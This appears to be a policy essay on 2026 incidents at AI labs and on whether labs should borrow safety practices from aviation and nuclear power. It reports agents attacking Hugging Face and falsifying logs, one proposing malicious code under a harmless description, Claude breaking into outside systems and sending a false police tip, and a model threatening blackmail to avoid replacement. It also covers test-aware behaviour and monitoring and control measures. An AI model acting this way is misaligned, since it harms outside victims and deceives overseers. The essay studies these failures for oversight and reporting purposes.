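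The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* objected that OpenAI had dictated these terms and limited the inquiry to a single week. The agreed period was longer, but the researchers mostly read records from about one week. America's National Transportation Safety Board also depends on manufacturers for data and expertise, but no manufacturer chooses which weeks it may study or deletes lines from its reports.

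METR took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000. Its researchers knew that a harsh report might discourage other labs from inviting investigators in. They say this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but not their main conclusions. Any investigator who needs a lab's invitation will face the same pressure, however honest they are.

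### What Anthropic found in its records

OpenAI's announcement on 21 July prompted a competitor, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to begin reviewing its own security tests two days later. Anthropic found that Claude had broken into the systems of three outside organisations. According to a letter from members of Congress, published by the Office of Rep. Casar, the earliest case dated from April and had gone undetected for about three months.

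Reviewing its records was a much better reaction than deciding that the failure could not happen at Anthropic. The company already had the records and lacked only a reason to read them, which suggests that it could have done the review earlier.

Anthropic's explanation changed as it investigated. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), Anthropic first described a misunderstanding with an outside company that helped run the tests. Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the test computers were connected, so Claude treated real organisations as part of the exercise. A correct connection setting would have prevented the break-ins.

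In September Anthropic added that the model had problems too. Claude had tended to dismiss or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, and it had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. Correcting the setting would not remove either tendency. If Anthropic had stopped at the misunderstanding, as investigators might have stopped at pilot error after the 737 crashes, it would have had much less reason to change the model.

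The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Anthropic then widened its search, using its own models to scan 481 million records and pick out 9.2 million, about 2%, for closer examination. In August this search found an incident from January.

More cases followed in October, when Anthropic disclosed that Claude had submitted forms on outside websites, including government ones, during automated testing. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*, the model's instructions listed actions to avoid, including creating accounts and submitting anything destructive, but did not explicitly forbid filling in forms.

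Claude also submitted 20 applications for American visas. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* dates one to May and 19 to August. The August applications came after Anthropic had announced its first break-ins on 30 July. The company was already investigating its security tests by then, but it had not applied the lesson to this other kind of testing.

| Event in 2026 | When it happened | When the lab discovered its role | Delay |
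|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | 9 days |
| False police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 72 days |
| Claude's break-in in April | April | July | About 3 months |
| First visa application | May | Late September | About 4 months |
| Incident found by the wider search | January | August | About 7 months |

Anthropic took nine days to tell the police about the false tip after discovering it. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026) quotes the department as calling the total delay of more than two months "unacceptable". Nearly 90% of that delay passed before Anthropic knew about the tip, so faster notification would have shortened it only slightly. The nine days still need explaining, because telling one police department about one form does not require a finished investigation.

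A flight recorder has an advantage over these records because investigators know to open it after a crash. Nothing as obvious as a crash happened when Claude filled in a form. Lowenstein Sandler, an American law firm, points out that the company that caused the harm may own the evidence and may not look at it until an outsider gives it a reason to.

Anthropic said that these cases had "minimal real-world impact", which is accurate, but partly because of other people's defences. The police website marked the tip as spam before any detective saw it, and the State Department did not process the visa applications because they were incomplete. People tend to judge a near miss as favourably as a real success, and a company that ranks its incidents by the damage they caused may make the same mistake. The police, by contrast, said that their safeguards did not make the false tip any less serious.

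Anthropic has since restricted its models' internet access during testing. It says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it has extended monitoring to most of its internal use of agents. It has also asked outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to a set of safe practices.

Anthropic also offered METR broader terms than OpenAI had. The initial agreement runs for eight weeks, covers records from outside the period of the incidents, and allows employees to share confidential information. But both sides must agree to any extension, so Anthropic could refuse one even if METR finds something that takes longer to investigate. The members of Congress complained that the company had declined to give them information they had asked for, and pressed it to publish METR's findings in full.

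### Incidents that outsiders found first

Outsiders sometimes discover a lab's failure before the lab announces it. On 4 September a group called Nightingale Collective reported that AI agents had written about 18,000 posts on a little-known German website, where they shared answers to a research task. The agents identified themselves as OpenAI's. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OpenAI responded that neither it nor the wider field had a clear standard for reporting misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what a model's developers intended.

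OpenAI later set out when it would notify other organisations. It started with cases in which its models might have bypassed security controls, made an online service less available, or otherwise harmed a website. It said it had contacted dozens of organisations, and it publishes anonymous summaries of these cases. Zvi criticises the company for releasing the news slowly and on Friday afternoons, when few people would notice, though he accepts that it had too many incidents to sort through quickly.

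Anonymous summaries protect the victims, some of whom may not want to reveal a weakness. They also make it hard for anyone else to check the lab's account, or to recognise that two summaries describe the same event.

Public databases fill only part of the gap. The AI Incident Database has separate entries for two of Claude's break-ins and another for unauthorised actions by Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents during tests by the British government's AI Security Institute. Each of the two break-ins has 16 reports, but most are press articles about the same disclosure, so they are not 16 independent observations. The OECD's incident monitor also draws on the news, and software wrote the summary in its entry on the same cases, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026).

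These databases help researchers find and compare cases that are already public. They could not have served as a warning to Hugging Face, because they would have included the agents' behaviour in May only if someone at OpenAI had made it public.

### Reporting rules in December 2026

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires labs to report "critical safety incidents" to a state office. Labs have 15 days to report after discovering an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury (Jones Day, *California Enacts SB 53, Setting New Standards For Frontier AI Safety Disclosures*, 2025). A large lab that fails to report can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

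The law sets a high threshold for reporting. Labs must report deaths and injuries that result from losing control of a model or from someone stealing or altering it. They must also report harm from a "catastrophic risk", defined as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Labs must report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

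California officials said the attack on Hugging Face did not meet the law's threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara. The law was designed around catastrophes and can easily miss their precursors. Its wording makes the officials' conclusion unsurprising, since nobody was hurt. Agents had falsified some of their records, but in the cases METR saw, their written reasoning was about fooling a scoring program, not people. One agent proposed a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding description, but it was trying to deceive Hugging Face, not OpenAI.

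The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice suggests deadlines, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI notified the EU authorities about Hugging Face. The EU does not require an independent investigation or require labs to share what they learn with competitors.

The reporting deadlines in California and the European code start when a lab learns of an incident. Anthropic told the Philadelphia police nine days after discovering the false tip. If the tip had counted as a critical safety incident, reporting it to California that same day would have met the 15-day limit, even though Claude had sent the tip 81 days earlier. This kind of deadline makes labs report faster but gives them no reason to search for incidents, so a lab that never reads its records may have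 nothing to report.

The federal government became involved on 9 October, the day Anthropic published its latest cases. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump had set up five days earlier, announced that labs must notify anyone their models had affected and help fix the problem. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) quotes the force's leaders as calling this "not optional". They did not say how they would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that did not comply.

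Jay Clayton, who heads the task force, said on 17 October that a lab is responsible if its product hacks a website. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026) reports that the task force was still considering whether to make reporting mandatory. Its recommendations to the president are due 120 days after its creation, at the start of February 2027. The demand of 9 October therefore seems to rest more on political pressure than on a settled legal duty.

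### GovAI's proposals and the objections to them

GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, makes seven recommendations in its brief. The first two are to require reports of near misses and of incidents that models cause during training, testing and internal use. The agents' message board in May would probably have qualified under both. Existing rules focus mainly on harm that has already happened, whereas all the main cases of 2026 began inside a lab before anyone outside noticed.

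GovAI also wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. A law could give investigators access to the decisions that METR was not allowed to examine, and they would not need an invitation from each lab.

Two further recommendations are that governments specify which data AI labs must keep as evidence, and that there be more reliable ways to trace an agent to the company running it. Hugging Face learned whose agents had attacked it only when OpenAI got in touch about the stolen credentials. With better tracing, it could have contacted OpenAI first, perhaps during the attack.

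The sixth proposal is to test "safe harbours", which would protect labs from some penalties if they report failures early and candidly. The last is to require labs to plan a fix for each failure, check that they have carried it out, and share the lesson with the rest of the industry.

Labs have mostly lobbied against regulation, but not all of them oppose mandatory reporting. In September OpenAI asked Congress to require prompt written notice whenever a model gets around security controls. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, also wants mandatory reporting. He says that because reporting is still voluntary, he cannot tell whether the Hugging Face attack was unprecedented. Clayton supports a thorough reporting process but does not want it to hold back new developments.

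The number of near misses is a more practical difficulty. Zvi cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were together looking into tens of thousands of security incidents. If a regulator received 20,000 reports a year and spent two hours on each, it would need about 20 people to read them full time. Labs could share the screening, as nuclear companies do through INPO. The screening would have to keep some reports that look odd but harmless, because the first message on the agents' board was only a request for a missing file.

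Safe harbours involve a harder compromise. A lab that expects a fine for every incident has a reason not to search its old records, and Anthropic's search led to several embarrassing discoveries that it might have avoided by not looking. But full protection would leave the Philadelphia police and Hugging Face with no remedy for events they did nothing to cause. The American aviation system waives penalties only for inadvertent violations. Applying this rule to AI would mean deciding what counts as inadvertent when a lab restarts a test two days after discovering that its agents have taken over part of its network.

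## Which of these practices suit AI labs

GovAI's proposals would apply rules from aviation and nuclear power to AI labs. Whether labs should also adopt the habits of high-reliability organisations is an older question, which a regulator cannot decide for them because their staff would have to practise those habits every day.

### The argument for borrowing

Dietterich's *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018) made an early case for copying high-reliability organisations. People always use an AI system within some organisation, so he argued that if a mistake could be catastrophic, the people and the software together must work as a high-reliability organisation. Where they cannot, he argued, nobody should use the software.

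His example was face recognition. Police in South Wales tried it at 15 public events, where it picked out 234 people wanted on warrants and raised 2,451 false alarms, so about 91% of its alarms were wrong. Police can cope with this if someone has time to check each alarm, but an officer wearing a body camera and facing a suspect who may be armed has no time to check. The same software can therefore be acceptable in one organisation and dangerous in another.

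Dietterich cites a precedent from Paul Scharre, who describes how the US Navy adopted high-reliability practices on its Aegis cruisers after one of them shot down an Iranian airliner by mistake. These cruisers carry an autonomous defence system.

In October 2026, David Robinson, who had led the writing of the safety reports OpenAI published with new models, explained in The Atlantic why he had left the company. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, reports his view that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error" but that this no longer works. He wanted labs to learn from nuclear plants: "AI companies don't know how – but other people do."

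Robinson told NPR that the old approach had suited chatbots, but agents take actions in the world and need far more rigour (WBOI, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*). At an airport, a tired mechanic can tick the wrong box without causing a crash, because someone or something else will catch the mistake. He also thinks that a major loss of control over AI would do much more harm than a single nuclear meltdown (Engadget, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*).

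*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) rejects the idea that AI is too novel for the existing science of safety. One of its examples is Boeing's argument that new software on the 737 MAX was acceptable because it had worked on a military tanker, the KC-46. The two aircraft differed in important ways, and Boeing did not tell pilots about the differences. A lab makes the same kind of inference if it uses a model's good behaviour as a chatbot to predict how it will behave as an agent with internet access.

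### Three disasters and four mechanisms

Barkett and colleagues make the most detailed comparison. They find four mechanisms behind the Challenger, Three Mile Island and 737 MAX disasters, and argue that all four now operate at AI labs. First, commercial pressure makes caution look like an obstacle. Second, people take past success as proof of safety. Third, information fails to pass between departments, a problem Vaughan called structural secrecy. Fourth, outside oversight loses its independence.

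Much of this fits the events of 2026. What one OpenAI team saw in May did not reach the leaders responsible for the response in July, and the June test continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. Labs also write, carry out and enforce most of their own safety policies, just as Boeing's employees did much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX.

Three Mile Island resembles what happened at OpenAI less closely. Barkett and colleagues blame a habit of informal workarounds in the control room, but the crew cut back the emergency pumps because they had been trained to. The warning that stalled inside Babcock & Wilcox is a closer match.

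The choice of cases is a bigger problem, because all three organisations had disasters. Suppose that commercial pressure is present at every organisation that has a disaster and at 80% of those that do not. Finding it at a lab then raises the odds of disaster by a factor of only

1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25

Estimating that 80% requires studying organisations that stayed safe. Diablo Canyon was also under commercial pressure, but its radiation staff could stop the work.

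Barkett and colleagues say they chose these disasters because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and that the cases show how the mechanisms work but not how often they end in failure. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found the same drift in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. That makes it more likely that labs drift too, but it also weakens the prediction of disaster, because some of those industries have excellent safety records.

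They do propose a useful test. Changes to a lab's safety policies should follow new information about safety if the lab is learning, but follow competitors' launches and become steadily more permissive if it is normalising deviance. The evidence from OpenAI in 2026 is mixed. The company restarted its tests very quickly in July, but Constantin reports that in the week of Robinson's essay it shelved a planned model launch after the model failed safety tests. A company may also tighten its rules while the press is watching and relax them later, so applying the test will require several years of policy revisions.

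### Rituals and cheap failures

Some people who are very worried about AI doubt that labs should adopt these practices. They point out that a checklist works in a cockpit or an operating theatre because people already know which steps are right. Nobody can write such a list for training a model whose abilities are unknown until it has been trained. If a lab imposes burdensome rules that do not fit the work, its staff will follow them without care and then discover that skipping a step has no visible consequence. The rules would then produce the normalisation of deviance they were meant to prevent.

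Kroll and colleagues favour borrowing such practices, but they have a similar worry about "unvalidated risk-reduction rituals", such as audits and documents that nobody has shown to improve safety.

Checklists suit engineering better than research, and much of what went wrong in 2026 was ordinary engineering. For example, Anthropic's test computers were connected to the internet when they should not have been. Checking the connection before a test belongs on a checklist, and it doesn't require any theory of how the model thinks.

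The sceptics are also right that a lab has less in common with an airline than with a company that designs aircraft. Test pilots fly a new aircraft a little faster each time, and engineers study the data before allowing the next step. Labs could adopt this practice more easily than air traffic control routines.

OpenAI would say that it already works in steps. Under what it calls iterative deployment, it releases models gradually and learns from how people use them. The best argument for this is that most AI failures have so far done little harm. OpenAI began to withdraw its flattering version of ChatGPT within three days, without waiting years for an investigation. An airline that learned this way would kill passengers, but chatbots' errors have mostly been small enough for the kind of resilience that Wildavsky favoured.

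A lab can have many minor failures and still have a severe one next. If each incident has a one-in-20,000 chance of becoming severe, a lab that has 20,000 incidents has about a 63% chance of at least one severe one. Iterative deployment is also a policy for public releases, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing, so slower releases would not have stopped them.

When OpenAI answered Robinson, it said it was tightening the security of its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. It did not defend trial and error. A spokesperson told NPR that the company was making sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure". That is the right aim, but it requires OpenAI to know how capable its models are and how well its controls work, and in July it was wrong about the controls.

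Barkett and colleagues suggest a reasonable compromise. A lab could keep releasing models in stages but require positive evidence of safety before each stage, and give the power to halt to people who are not responsible for the launch. Going ahead with every stage unless someone proves a danger would recreate the conditions of the Challenger teleconference.

### What each practice needs

Each practice worked in its original industry under particular conditions, and labs meet some of them better than others.

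| Practice | What made it work elsewhere | Whether labs have it |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness of vulnerability | Staff could act on a doubt by stopping the work | Plenty of worry, less clarity about who can stop what |
| Near-miss reporting | Legal protection, and a collector with no power to punish | No, though automatic records do part of the job |
| Outside investigation | A legal right to evidence | No, access depends on the lab's consent |
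| Sharing across the industry | Similar plants, little competition and a shared fate | Mostly no |
| Drills | Realistic simulators and a regulator that required practice | Simulators, but no requirement |
| General-purpose defences | Knowledge of a few symptoms that many faults have in common | For containing agents, but not for judging their intentions |

### Worry, stopping and speaking up

Barkett and colleagues concede that people building AI are much more aware of its dangers than NASA or Boeing were of theirs, and that for some labs this awareness is part of the brand. But people who worry about a distant catastrophe can still find a harmless explanation for an odd message in today's logs. The responders who let the test continue in June, for example, worked for a company that had been warning about dangerous AI for years.

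Stopping is technically easier for a lab than it was for NASA. Training software saves copies of the model during a run, so staff can usually pause the run and resume it later without losing much except time. The main drawback is that competitors keep working during the pause. A lab can limit this drawback by letting any employee stop a single run for a few hours while a more senior person decides whether to stop the others.

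OpenAI learned the value of such a rule in 2019. While tidying the code, researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the reward used to train a language model, so it learned to produce the most offensive text it could. The people hired to rate its answers could see this happening, but the researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished. The researchers later suggested copying the cord that Toyota's assembly workers pull to stop the line.

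Reporting is harder for AI labs to adopt. Pilots report their mistakes to NASA partly because NASA cannot punish them, and American AI labs have no equivalent body to report to. In one respect, labs need such a body less than airlines do, because software can record everything an agent does even if nobody reports it. But those records do not show what employees noticed, or why they decided it did not matter.

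In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI fired three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were really fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that his former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried the company would search their personal phones.

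Outsiders cannot tell who is right. Either way, a just culture requires employees to know beforehand what they may disclose and to whom, and these events have probably left many of them unsure. Barkett and colleagues recommend a confidential reporting system outside the labs, which would at least give staff someone they could safely tell.

### Investigating something that may know it is watched

Investigators of the 737 crashes had only a few measurements from an old flight recorder and took years to make a valve jam in tests. Someone investigating an AI agent may have every command it issued and much of its written reasoning. They can also rerun the same model in the same situation as often as they like. If a model misbehaves in 1% of runs, 300 runs have about a 95% chance of showing the misbehaviour at least once (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95).

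Labs could use the same ability to find out which safety practices work. No airline or hospital has managed to do this for a complete high-reliability programme. Suppose a lab makes 10,000 runs in a properly sealed environment, where 1% of runs normally produce an incident, and adds a new safeguard to a random half of them. If the safeguard halves the risk, the lab should expect about 25 incidents with it and 50 without it. Chance would seldom produce a difference that large. The tens of thousands of incidents that overwhelm human readers would make such experiments unusually informative, but only about common failures.

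Both methods assume that a model, like a valve on a test bench, behaves the same way when someone is studying it. Robinson warns that the newest models may recognise a test and give answers that score well, then act differently in real use. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, conclude more cautiously from experiments on deception that good behaviour under one form of oversight may not carry over to another with different tools, incentives or monitoring. An investigator who repeats a run 300 times without seeing the problem may therefore have learned only how the model behaves in repeated runs. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had also influenced one another, so rerunning one alone would leave out much of the cause.

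Written records can also mislead. METR found logs that agents had partly falsified. Investigators should compare an agent's account with evidence it could not have altered, such as network traffic stored on a separate system.

AI labs also have less theory to help them interpret what they find. In July 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute criticised tests for "scheming", which check whether a model secretly works against its developers. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, the institute said many of these studies relied on anecdotes and lacked control conditions, and compared them to 1970s research that mistakenly credited chimpanzees with sign language.

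In the best-known test, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal a fictional employee's affair if he went ahead and replaced it. The researchers had deliberately removed its gentler options until it did something shocking. They defend such tests as a way to find out what a model can do, and the tests are useful for that. But someone deciding whether to stop a run needs to know how often a model would do such things unprompted, and the tests are much less informative about that.

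At an AI lab, even a correct finding may soon be out of date. The 737's rudder valve had been in service for decades, so replacing it removed a danger from thousands of aircraft for years to come. OpenAI had a new flagship model about four months after the July attack. Lessons about one model's quirks will not last long at that pace, but lessons about training methods, test software and staff decisions should last longer, because labs reuse these from one model to the next. OpenAI's discovery that impossible tasks encourage agents to cheat is one such lesson.

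### Rivals without a shared fate

Nuclear companies share lessons through INPO largely because an accident at one plant could close the others. An AI lab probably has less to gain by warning its rivals. It has only a handful of them, although a warning could greatly reduce the risk at each because failures at labs are frequent. The most uncertain factor is *S*, the loss to one company from an accident at another, because a rival's embarrassment might even bring a lab new customers.

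So far American labs have had little reason to fear a shared shutdown. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the administration has repeatedly rejected calls for sweeping legislation. But *S* is not zero. After the attack on Hugging Face, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, began investigating several AI companies, and lawyers expect it to demand documents and testimony from executives. A catastrophe would probably change the politics quickly, but the warning would come too late.

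Labs also have more to hide from each other than local electricity monopolies did, because a full account of why an agent misbehaved may reveal how the company trained it, and a competitor could use that. Labs could sensibly start by sharing facts that have little commercial value, such as which sandbox weakness an agent used or what kind of task made it cheat. Anthropic found its own break-ins after reading OpenAI's brief announcement, so even a short warning can be useful.

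### Drills and defences that need no diagnosis

Drills are probably the easiest practice to adopt. An airline needs an expensive simulator to rehearse an emergency, but a lab can build a realistic copy of its own network and release a harmless program that behaves like a runaway agent. If the staff on duty aren't warned, the lab could measure how long they take to notice and whether they can stop everything. OpenAI's staff might have learned from a drill before July that they had no complete list of what was running.

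General-purpose defences are harder for AI labs to adopt. Reactor operators can respond to a loss of coolant without diagnosing its cause because engineers know that many different faults bring the water closer to boiling. Nobody has found a comparable single measurement that falls as an AI model becomes less trustworthy.

Labs can still respond to what an agent does. If a test should involve only ten computers, an attempt to contact an eleventh is a reason to stop, whether the agent is malicious, confused or following a badly written instruction. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend letting the model propose actions while separate software decides which it may carry out. Low-risk actions could go ahead automatically, medium-risk ones would need a person's approval, and the most dangerous would need independent checks.

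A list of permitted actions could also have stopped Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police, because it blocks even actions that nobody thought to forbid. But an agent that may do only what someone has approved is less useful and will often have to wait. The delay is well worth it in a test of dangerous abilities, but companies will be tempted to approve almost everything for everyday office work.

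Several layers of defence help only if they fail for different reasons, as the flood at Blayais showed. If the same company trained two monitors on similar data, they may have the same blind spots, in which case the second will add little. Dietterich recommended combining diverse models for this reason. Human reviewers are a different kind of layer, but Kasneci and Kasneci warn that human oversight can become fictional when reviewers lack the time, evidence or authority to reject what a system proposes.

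### Outsiders inside the labs

No American law gives an independent body the right to investigate a lab as the NTSB investigates a crash. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a voluntary substitute called embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a lab with roughly the same access as an employee. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to do the same.

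Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic would pay for this work and already ran a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the lab. They are right, because Accenture has more to lose if Faculty angers Anthropic than if it writes a lenient report.

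Anthropic's next choice was better. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, it gave METR's staff company laptops, office space and internal tools similar to the ones its own risk teams use. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic may ask it to remove only narrow kinds of information, such as customer data and model architecture details, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. These terms apply only to METR, the sole evaluator at the top of a three-level system. Evaluators at the lowest level still need Anthropic's permission to publish.

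This resembles the position of the NRC's resident inspectors, who have offices at American nuclear plants and the same access as regular employees. However, federal regulation requires plants to give the inspectors that access, so a plant cannot withdraw it after an unwelcome report.

Six people are also too few to read most of the records. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security specialist Jacob Krell objects that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. Anthropic's own search picked out 9.2 million records. If six people split these between them and spent one minute on each, they would need nearly 13 years of full-time work. They will have to sample the records or rely on AI models to read them.

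OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi thinks that OpenAI chose the organisations well but that the terms fall far short of what Altman promised.

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against the company and whether its safeguards would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by reward. It had proposed a much broader survey. The two have provisionally agreed on a further study of OpenAI's monitoring, but not on its scope.
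- Transluce will spend six weeks checking the quality of OpenAI's tests for misaligned behaviour, and cannot publish results about models that the company uses only internally. The two intend a longer assessment in early 2027.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety policies. They cannot read the company's internal chat and may talk only to certain employees. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though it can report that OpenAI refused to confirm it. The three fired researchers, who had worked closely on METR's report about Hugging Face, say these arrangements make it easy for the company to hide things.

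Some of the questions that METR could not examine in August therefore still cannot be examined, but the new agreements should produce better evidence about the models. Transluce's work fills a gap, because a lab may not discover that its tests are weak until something goes wrong.

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that, to protect trade secrets, labs have considered barring evaluators at one lab from working at another at the same time. This would remove a major benefit of outside visitors. INPO's borrowed inspectors are valuable partly because they carry good ideas from plant to plant. A lab's fear of leaks is understandable, but a waiting period or a ban on discussing training methods would protect its secrets while preserving more of this benefit.

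### The White House accord

The other substitute is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a single page of voluntary promises. Each company will monitor its models during training and use, and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor will examine both, and an independent committee of the board will review the findings and make sure managers fix any problems.

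This arrangement is sound on paper because it divides authority much as the US Navy's submarine programme does and involves the board, as INPO does when managers are stubborn. The companies have also agreed to meet regularly and set safety standards, which could eventually lead to something like INPO.

The accord has no penalty for companies that do not comply, whereas insurers and a regulator back INPO. Baker Botts notes that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that its controls do not appear to cover the wider industry. The companies that signed also hire their own auditors, who may hesitate to offend a client.

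CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed on 3 December to set up their internal teams and hire an auditor by the end of the month. They are to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" for their board committees to meet by the same day. The auditors may therefore start work a month before they have a minimum standard to audit against. The president's task force is due to report at about the same time, so it will have almost no evidence of whether the accord is working.
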